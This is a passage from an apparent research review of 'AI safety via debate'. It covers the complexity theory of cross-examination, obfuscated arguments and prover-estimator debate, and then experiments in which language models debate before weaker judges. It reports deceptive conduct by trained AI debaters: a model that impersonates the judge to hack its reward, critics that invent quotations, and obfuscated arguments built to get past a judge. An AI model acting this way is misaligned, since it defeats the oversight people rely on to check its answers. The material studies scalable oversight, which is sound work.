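| NEXP | Two separated provers, who may be allies | Two competing provers who can question copies of each other |

The arrangements in the last column require stronger assumptions. A proof with two separated provers allows for both of them lying, but in debate the verifier relies on Bob wanting to expose Alice and playing optimally. If he colluded with her, he could name a condition that her answers satisfy, and the verifier would accept a false claim.

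Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. This is a sensible rule of thumb for contracts and research papers, where a person has to make some of the judgments, but it matters less for tasks with an exact specification. For those, Chen and colleagues point to work by Amit and others on models that use the older methods to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, since the oracle does not limit what the debaters can work out.

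### Checking one step of a written computation

The debaters in the NEXP proof would have to do an impossible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues excluded problems with exponentially long solutions so that honest debaters could finish in a reasonable time. Their 2023 theorem covers computations that take a polynomial number of steps, some of which may be questions to a human.

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation.
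2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The verifier reads those entries and checks that step.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps does not follow from the entries it uses, and Bob can find that step by running the computation once himself. If all her steps are right, he has no error to point to. The side that is right therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

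For a computation of T steps, where each question to the oracle has at most l bits, the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T. The verifier needs time proportional to l log T and asks the oracle a constant number of questions, however large T is. If checking a contract took a million steps, a person would have to judge only the disputed step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol without cross-examination, which uses the halving method. Its verifier has to read the entire memory at every halving, so its time grows with the size of the memory, S, instead of l. With a memory of a million bits and questions of a thousand bits, cross-examination reduces the verifier's work roughly a thousandfold, but in this theorem it does not extend debate to a larger class of problems.

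They use "cross-examination" more broadly than Barnes and colleagues did. Their definition lets the debaters and the verifier question separate copies, and it also lets the verifier read selected parts of a debate. The three-step protocol uses only the selective reading. Alice has to write everything down before Bob chooses a step, which commits her to her answers, so nobody has to question a copy. This works only because the computation is short enough to write out.

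A second version, which again uses copies of the debaters, allows for disagreement between people by having the oracle answer yes with some probability. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, and the debaters need a random number that neither of them controls. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and keep only what follows the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random as long as one side chooses at random and the other cannot see that choice before making its own. Alice writes 1 if the result is no greater than her stated probability, and 0 otherwise. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the verifier checks that probability by asking people.

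In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews the published studies and leaves one out because she estimates that three quarters of people would call its methods clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call its methods clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

The number of human judgments the verifier needs grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the computation is to changes in human judgment, but not with the length of the computation. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of a final yes shifts by less than K times that amount. The constant is enormous, however. In the published protocol with K = 1, Alice's estimate has to be within 1/600 of the raters' average, and the verifier needs about 20 million ratings to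 check it. K can also be as large as the number of steps in the computation, and debate no longer reduces the verifier's work once K reaches about the square root of that number. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend people to judge disputed steps only during training. Once the system is in use, no person takes part, and Alice's answer stands unless Bob points out a flaw. The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict human judgment very accurately, and it treats that judgment as the standard of correctness. If people reliably misjudge some kind of study, the debate will reproduce their mistake. One problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open is whether the results still hold if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

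### How much a judge must read

The judge's reading time is measured separately. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier has to read to reach the right verdict. The count includes bits of the original question as well as the debate.

Their basic protocol again has one side write everything and the other point to an error. It uses a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, that computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The verifier reads Bob's choice, the gate's output and the two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, that is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

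The same method shortens any ordinary debate. After the debate ends, Alice also writes out the calculation the verifier would have used to reach its verdict, and Bob looks for an error in it. The verifier then checks one gate of that calculation instead of doing all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses this to prove that the verifier can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The converse also holds if the verifier may receive some extra information that depends only on n.

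No protocol can do much better. A verifier that reads q bits, choosing each one based on the ones before it, can reach fewer than 2^q different positions across all possible runs. If all n bits of the question can affect the answer, the verifier must be able to reach each of them, so q must be at least log₂ n, or about 20 for a million-bit question. A verifier that tosses coins and may err a third of the time can read at most three fewer bits.

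The number of queries in the theorem depends on the size of the circuit. For a million-bit input and a circuit with n³ gates, the formula gives about 63 queries, which is still very little to read. The paper's conclusion gives about 20 for an input of that length, however complex the problem, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

In the 1990s, Condon and others had already shown that a referee who tosses coins can judge a debate by reading a fixed number of its bits, as Feigenbaum describes. This is consistent with the lower bound of log₂ n because their count left out the bits of the question, which the referee could read freely. Their players also had to encode their moves using methods from the PCP theorem, a result on proofs that a verifier can check at a few random places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the PCP theorem fails when the computation uses a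 black box such as human judgment. In the newer protocol, Alice writes plain values and Bob says where to look.

Neither result measures human time directly. A person can check in a moment whether a gate computed "and" correctly, but may have to read several other paragraphs of a contract to judge one. The 2026 protocol also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a verifier whose calculation everyone can inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list more realistic debaters, questions about human values and tests with language models as open problems.

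They also found that better lower bounds would be hard to prove. A proof that a problem in P requires at least log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that any circuit for the problem needs at least 8n gates. The best lower bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

### Verification without an opponent

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on an honest opponent, so they asked what a single prover could establish about a computation that uses an oracle. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method works for every such computation. For example, suppose a prover claims that an odd number of people out of a million would answer yes to a question. One false answer changes the result, so a verifier would have to check every person.

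The prospects are better when the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. For example, if 700 out of 1,000 people say yes, changing any 199 answers still leaves a majority for yes. To reverse the result, a prover must falsify many answers, so random checks are likely to find one. If it must falsify 5% of the answers, 60 random checks will find no false answers less than 5% of the time.

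Random checks are not enough if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could change what it says the earlier answers were after learning which later answers the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues therefore make the prover begin by sending a checksum for each batch of questions and answers, which is a short value calculated from the whole batch. The prover must later show that the batches it relies on match those checksums. This limits its freedom to change them, as saving a copy of Alice limits hers, but does not require separating anyone.

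If changing a fraction ε of the oracle's answers would not change the output, the paper's most efficient protocol makes a number of oracle queries proportional to 1/ε. This protocol protects only against provers that run in polynomial time, but other versions hold against provers with unlimited computing power. A single query is enough if the oracle has a suitable algebraic form. A database can be converted to this form, but nobody knows how to convert human judgment.

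Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every judgment being right is unreliable. This is reasonable for a survey of opinion or a review of many studies, but less convincing for their example of a legal contract, which one bad clause can ruin. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which protects against a careless reader. But a prover could still falsify all the answers about one clause while changing only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas in a debate Bob could point to that clause.

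Li and colleagues' debate protocol also penalises claims that depend too heavily on a few pieces of evidence. They show that the robustness condition is a special case of their own condition when applied to one step of an argument. Chen and colleagues need the whole computation in explicit form at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice break the problem down as the debate proceeds.

### Ranking proposals by complexity class

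In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used complexity classes to compare debate with rival methods for supervising AI. He assumed that the human can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, and that training produces a model that plays optimally. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes any optimal model answer correctly. The human need not be able to check the answers.

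Hubinger first placed several of the proposals in PSPACE, then found a stronger proof within a week. The revised ranking below goes from smallest class to largest.

- **P:** training a model to imitate a person.
- **PSPACE:** debate without cross-examination.
- **EXP**, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time: most forms of amplification. Recursive reward modelling, in which trained models help people to evaluate new ones, also belongs here. So does market making, in which one model predicts a person's eventual opinion and another looks for arguments that would change it.
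- **NEXP:** debate with cross-examination.
- **R**, all the yes-or-no problems that a computer can settle in a finite time: versions of amplification and market making that let the human handle pointers to texts too long to read.

These are all lower bounds, so a proposal could move up if someone found a better proof, as several did in that first week. The ranking also depends on small differences in the rules. Allowing pointers is enough to raise amplification from EXP to R, though it would be odd to conclude that pointers make it safer than debate.

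A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a more basic objection. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in a reasonable time. If P and PSPACE differ, most of these proposals would solve such problems at optimal play, so no real system can play optimally. The arguments that the proposals are safe describe optimal systems, so we can't be certain that they apply to the systems developers would actually train.

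Another commenter replied that the classes are an analogy, as Irving and colleagues had intended. A person can solve a small instance of a generally hard puzzle but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size, while a person has a fixed amount of both. The commenter also thought it useful to know what would happen at the optimum. Engineers have more confidence in a learning algorithm if someone has proved that it would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power, even though they will never have either.

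The first commenter answered that Hubinger seemed to mean the classes literally in the post, and the objection succeeds on that reading. The reply still supports a weaker use of the theorems. If a protocol rewards lying even under optimal play, better training won't fix it, so proving that honesty wins under optimal play rules out one kind of failure. The proof doesn't show that a system somewhat short of optimal will be mostly honest. The analogy also doesn't give much meaning to the gap between PSPACE and NEXP, since both are far beyond what any real debater could do.

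The objection applies less to the 2023 theorem because its honest debaters need only polynomial time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about that work, compares its aim to that of cryptography, where researchers prove guarantees from clearly stated assumptions that they try to keep close to how real systems behave. For debate, the assumption most in doubt is that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

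## Arguments that neither debater can check

Cross-examination stops Alice from changing what her argument means, but Bob still has to decide which part to attack. In the NEXP theorem, he has unlimited computing power to do so. The write-up that introduced cross-examination also describes how a liar could exploit a Bob with limited computing power. In what Barnes and colleagues called the long computation problem, Alice gives an argument so long or confusing that neither side fully understands it. Under the rules at the time, the judge had to treat the argument as correct if Bob could not show a flaw.

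### The two pipes

In one debate, Barnes played both sides. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, and had a simpler counterargument based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, but could not find the false step.

Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on the possibility that a judge would find the simpler argument more convincing, because a judge needs to understand the subject to weigh two whole arguments.

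### Eight errors in 1,024 blocks

They also describe a counting problem. Suppose a range is made up of 1,024 blocks. The debaters can count the primes in one block exactly, but can only estimate the number in anything larger. They happen to know that the whole range contains 50,000 primes. Alice claims it contains 50,008.

She estimates the number in each half, sees that her estimates don't add up to 50,008, and spreads the difference evenly between them. Both figures look reasonable. Bob knows that at least one is wrong, but his own estimates are too rough for him to tell which, so he picks a half at random. It contains about four of the eight errors. The next split leaves about two, and the third leaves about one, in a part with 128 blocks.

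From then on, only one side of each split is wrong. Bob must guess correctly on all seven remaining splits, or he arrives at a block where Alice's figure is right and loses. His chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, the same as the fraction of blocks that are faulty (8 of 1,024). He would need 89 debates to have an even chance of catching her once. With a million blocks and the same eight errors, he would need about 91,000.

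Questioning copies of Alice does not help Bob find the errors. The copies all use the same method, so ten of them asked about the same part of the range can all give the same wrong figure. Alice doesn't know where the errors are either, so she isn't hiding them. Her copies' answers commit her to a figure for every part, but Bob still has to search for the wrong ones.

He could still use cross-examination to attack the conclusion. In the debate about the pipes, he could ask a copy of Alice whether perpetual motion is possible and show the judge that it said no. But he would then have to convince the judge that Alice's conclusion implies perpetual motion, and she could dispute that argument too.

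### The 2020 update

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on further debates between people. To qualify, judges now had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected careful readers who still needed the debaters' help. The debaters could also ask a "question-definer", who did not see the debate, what the original question meant.

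They had also added to each round the question of which answer its claims supported, so Bob could object when Alice's claims were true but misleading. Debaters could also state probabilities, which required a new scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Under a logarithmic score, she gets about 0.02 points more than Bob when the claim is true and about 5.3 fewer when it is false, so Bob does better on average.

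Another change let Bob express uncertainty about where an error was. If he knew that either A or B was false, but not which, he could give A a 50% chance of being true and B no chance of being true if A was.

None of this solved the long computation problem, which Barnes and Christiano now called the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument contains a few false steps among many true ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the false steps.

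Their simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime, which it is not. Bob shows that the number fails a standard primality test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice replies that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but if Bob could always tell which one, he could factor the number, which is thought to be infeasible. Alice then claims that Bob's proof must also contain a mistake, though she can't say where. If the judge checks steps at random, Bob's will always be right and Alice's will almost always be right.

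Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because Bob could explain that mistakes in his proof would be fairly easy to find. Alice's failure to find one therefore counts in his favour, whereas his own failure to find a factor means very little.

Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. The researchers thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they found no feature that reliably distinguished these from honest arguments. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 60 claims to be true and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, there is only a 55% chance that all of them are.

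The project's own members built these arguments and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples show that obfuscation is possible in elementary physics, but not how often it would succeed.

### Consistent and false

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for obfuscated arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, so Bob doesn't know which to attack.

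Alice then defends each claim with two more. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims that B implies A and that, if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Each round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds the false claim is one of 1,024.

These claims have exact logical meanings, so Alice has no ambiguity to exploit. They are also consistent with each other, because they would all be true if A and F were both true, whatever the truth about B and the other statements she brings in. Her copies could therefore answer any number of questions about the argument without a contradiction. The argument is wrong because of a fact about the world that neither debater knows.

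Consistent answers are good evidence against equivocation but weak evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's argument is sound, a 25% chance that she is equivocating and a 25% chance that the argument is obfuscated. Ten copies of Alice then give the same answer about what she meant. This would nearly always happen if the argument were sound or obfuscated, but almost never if Alice were equivocating and each copy chose between two meanings at random. The judge can almost rule out equivocation, but the chance that the argument is sound rises only to about two thirds, and questioning a hundred more copies would not raise it further.

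### What Barnes and Christiano concluded

The researchers had hoped that debate could verify anything a model knew, as long as some argument for it had steps that people could follow, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. They came to think this was too optimistic. In their view, judges could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it fail. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can verify from NEXP to MA, the class of problems where a prover writes out a short proof and the verifier may toss coins while checking it.

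One reader suggested making both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has the same restriction.

Experts often know things that they can't justify in this way. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems may distrust an argument because its approach feels messy. That can be a good reason for doubt, but it is hard to defend to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano concluded that developers would need either a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or ways to trust what models learn from data without checking each conclusion through debate.

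### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a game in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only states probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that she is right. On average, she earns a small reward in proportion to it.
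2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that subclaim.
5. In each round, the rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with what his new probabilities imply. Alice gains if he was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if he was wrong in the other direction.
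6. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The rewards grow from round to round, so the human judgment at the end counts most. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that they can't all be true. This lets him reject her claim without identifying the false part. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. If she hides the error again among ten further subclaims, Bob gives each a 99% chance, and she still gains nothing on average. Her only reward is from the first step, and it is small because Bob thought her answer was probably wrong.

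Alice now has to find an error in Bob's probabilities. The paper proves that, with somewhat more computation than Alice uses, Bob can produce probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth on average. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists, because the procedure it uses to construct him needs the right answers, so nobody could run it. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so each step can have only a few.

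The protocol keeps one feature of cross-examination. In the last round, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for the final subclaim, so Alice cannot adjust the evidence to suit the debate so far. Bob's probabilities address the problem of the hidden flaw.

### Stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still give each a 90% chance and say they can't all be true. An honest Alice can show only that one figure should have been 100%, an error of 0.1. With 100 subclaims, the error would be 0.01. To win, she needs an argument that stays convincing when each part is slightly in doubt.

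The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if changing the probabilities of its subclaims by at most ε can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. If all ten subclaims have to be true for the main claim to be true, ρ is 10. The 2025 version of the theorem required errors to shrink at each step. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake and let errors grow by a factor of ρ, but this requires more training. With d rounds, developers need about ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. For three rounds of ten subclaims that must all be true, that is 1,000 debates for an argument with only 1,000 final subclaims.

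An argument is more stable if it rests on several independent pieces of evidence and needs only most of them to be right. If three independent pieces each have a 90% chance of being right, at least two will be right 97% of the time. But the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, and ten studies that use the same faulty data are not independent. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, lists the question of when people can find independent evidence in practice as an open problem.

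They say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest Bob can still keep Alice from gaining by lying, but she may be unable to win with a true answer.

### Barnes's objection

In a discussion below the summary, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of method. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, asked why the result was not a bigger advance, given his view that obfuscation could now make debate less useful but not unsafe.

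Barnes answered that she had always seen it this way. The 2020 post was about how to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then reject many honest ones. She did not think the protocol solved the original examples, and pointed out that its stability condition excludes any proof in which every step has to be right.

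Irving added that Alice must also know the answers to all her subclaims. Otherwise she could encode any problem as a polynomial, as the provers do in the two-prover proof of NEXP, and get plenty of redundant evidence that no debater could compute.

Barnes is right about the original problem, but rejecting a sound argument is usually less dangerous than accepting a false one. For debaters of similar ability, the theorem allows the first mistake in order to avoid the second. Irving said the theorem no longer holds if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob.

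How much is lost in the trade depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her trials might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving said that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Both researchers wanted more studies with human participants.

### Tests and extensions in 2026

The theorem describes the best strategies, but training may not find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games. The agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

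Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob picks one at random for the next round, with a higher chance of picking those that matter more. He doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. He can also object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, Alice loses.

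Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim and that a majority is enough. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and Bob will find a mistake about a quarter of the time by picking one of them at random. If checking each paper leads to a similar vote, with three levels of votes in total, Bob reaches a false statement at least once in 64 debates on average. About 190 debates would catch her with 95% probability, although the full argument has 970,299 final subclaims. If she had said that exactly 50 papers supported her, Bob could object that a single mistake would overturn the majority.

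An argument that needs all 99 subclaims at every level gains nothing, because Bob might have to search nearly all 970,299. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Real debaters, however, learn patterns in what people accept, which may include a physicist's sense that an argument is messy. The theorem does not rule out a protocol that uses such patterns, but nobody has designed one with a comparable guarantee.

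## Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have compared debates with and without the rule that lets Bob question saved copies of Alice. Some related experiments let the judge ask questions, some had one language model question another, and one used two provers who could not read each other's answers. Only the last of these hid part of the exchange from those answering the questions.

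### What debate adds without cross-examination

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model scores the outputs instead of a person. In the baseline, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and earned a reward when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged her final answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who read Alice's solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. Bob earned whatever Alice lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure how well the training worked.

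Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text impersonating another participant, such as the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. Her peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without him (72.6%). Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on known answers.

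Some of Bob's critiques were dishonest. He often found steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current methods will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In this case, the restraint was a limit of 50 to 150 words. They report that Wells and others saw critics mislead the judge in a similar experiment. Questioning copies of Alice would not stop Bob from inventing quotations. It also would not settle what an ambiguous problem means, since Alice did not write the problem.

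Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped the weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. Alice wrote her reply after reading the critique, so she could adjust what she claimed to have meant. The researchers did not test a reply from a copy of Alice that had not seen the critique.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without any training. A proposer answered a question, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody opposes it. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

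The researchers scored the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall. They calculated F1 separately for right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
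| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this. The judge also checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

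Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. On these tasks, nearly all the judge's benefit came from a capable critic's opening opinion, and the critic had decided whether to agree before the speeches began. Cross-examination would have added little, because a debater can change its account only if it speaks more than once.

### Judges who question a single advocate

In many experiments on consultancy, the judge can question the consultant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (life built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each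 giving three speeches of up to 100 words.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In the consultancy version, one copy of Opus 4.5 argued for one statement and answered a judge's questions over the same number of rounds. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate and consultancy groups ended about nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with an average of about 100 people per experiment. The improvement within the debate group is stronger evidence than this difference.

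Carro and colleagues also told the debaters to keep to one line of argument, to stop them from exploiting ambiguous language and drifting towards the same position in different words. These debates would have been a poor test of cross-examination because the instruction suppressed the behaviour it is meant to catch.

Models did not benefit from debate as consistently as people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers often use models as cheap substitutes for human judges, but a rule that helps one kind of judge may not help the other.

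In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues compared 448 debate sessions with 448 consultancy sessions in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate judgments both among people who accepted the scientific consensus and among sceptics. Among those who accepted the consensus, consultancy also more often increased the confidence of judges who were wrong and stayed wrong.

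Earlier experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared human and GPT-4 debaters, with human judges for both. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people but only 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, even though the judges could question them.

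With GPT-4 in those roles, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference well within chance. Judges rated the AI debaters 1.6 on a five-point scale for engaging with their opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Debate offered little advantage when neither side attacked the other's case effectively. Individual judges also varied a great deal in accuracy, and the best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them.

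Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random. However, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone on tasks where the judge could see all the evidence.

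Such a consultant is a weak baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that an AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge does that whichever side the consultant takes, and the consultant is right half the time, the judge is also right half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is no better than chance. The consultants in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues defended answers they had produced themselves, which makes the comparison fairer.

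In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model to debate QuALITY questions against itself, and a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. According to Michael's talk, debate was the only format they tested in which stronger advocates significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

These experiments suggest that an opponent often helps a judge more than the chance to question a single advocate does. They cannot show how much the questions helped, because changing from consultancy to debate adds an opponent and may also remove the questions.

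### Adding questions to a debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared static and interactive debates more directly, using QuALITY questions. In static debates, human judges read a finished exchange between two models. In interactive debates, they could also write to the debaters between rounds. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception by language models, reports that this ability made little difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 88% of the time after debate and 60% without one, so even perfectly chosen questions could have added only about 12 points.

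In preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, Elasky and colleagues also let the judge ask questions between rounds. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left the questions out of their main experiment.

Both results are evidence against the idea that more questions always improve a debate. They are less informative about cross-examination in debate, where the opponent asks the questions. Bob may know which phrase is ambiguous, but a judge who has never seen the story or solved the problem has to guess what to ask about. The debaters in the interactive version could also see the earlier rounds when they answered, so one that had used a word in two senses could have chosen the safer sense before replying.

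Anthropic's debates had the same limitation. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that the two debaters and the judge shared a single running transcript, so each debater knew everything the judge knew about the debate so far. The researchers preferred this format to a debate organised as a tree of claims because they thought it was less brittle.

### Courtroom roles

Several recent systems have language models act as lawyers, but most leave out the questioning of witnesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models read a detective story and accuse different suspects. Each reconstructs the scene, makes an argument and gives a rebuttal. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) simulates a juvenile court in which a prosecutor and a defender argue about whether a young person will reoffend. Each agent plans privately before speaking, and they exchange opening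 statements, rebuttals and closing arguments. Neither system has a stage where one side questions the other.

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tests the value of a defence lawyer agent in a system that predicts verdicts. Removing the lawyer raised the measure of bias towards guilty verdicts from 23.2% to 38.8%. Replacing it with a general-purpose critic raised the measure to 56.4%, so an opponent helped only when it had a suitable role. Without other constraints, the lawyer argued for innocence regardless of the evidence and caused too many acquittals. The experiment did not test whether questioning a witness exposes a lie.

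*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) simulates trials that include questioning. Evaluators preferred the simulated prosecutor to a human at lawful questioning in only 40% of cases. The paper suggests that the model may not have understood rules such as the limits on leading questions. The simulated judge did somewhat better at keeping cross-examination within the law, with a preference rate of 55%. These ratings measure courtroom conduct, not whether the questions led to more accurate verdicts.

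### Models that question other models

In *PICon* (2026), one model interrogates another that is playing a person with a made-up background. The interrogator is instructed to assume the identity is false and to look for contradictions and fabricated facts. If the persona claims to have a job, the interrogator should eventually ask for the company, job title, manager's name, office location and route to work. Each answer has to fit the others, and Sanchirico thinks this burden makes lying hard for people.

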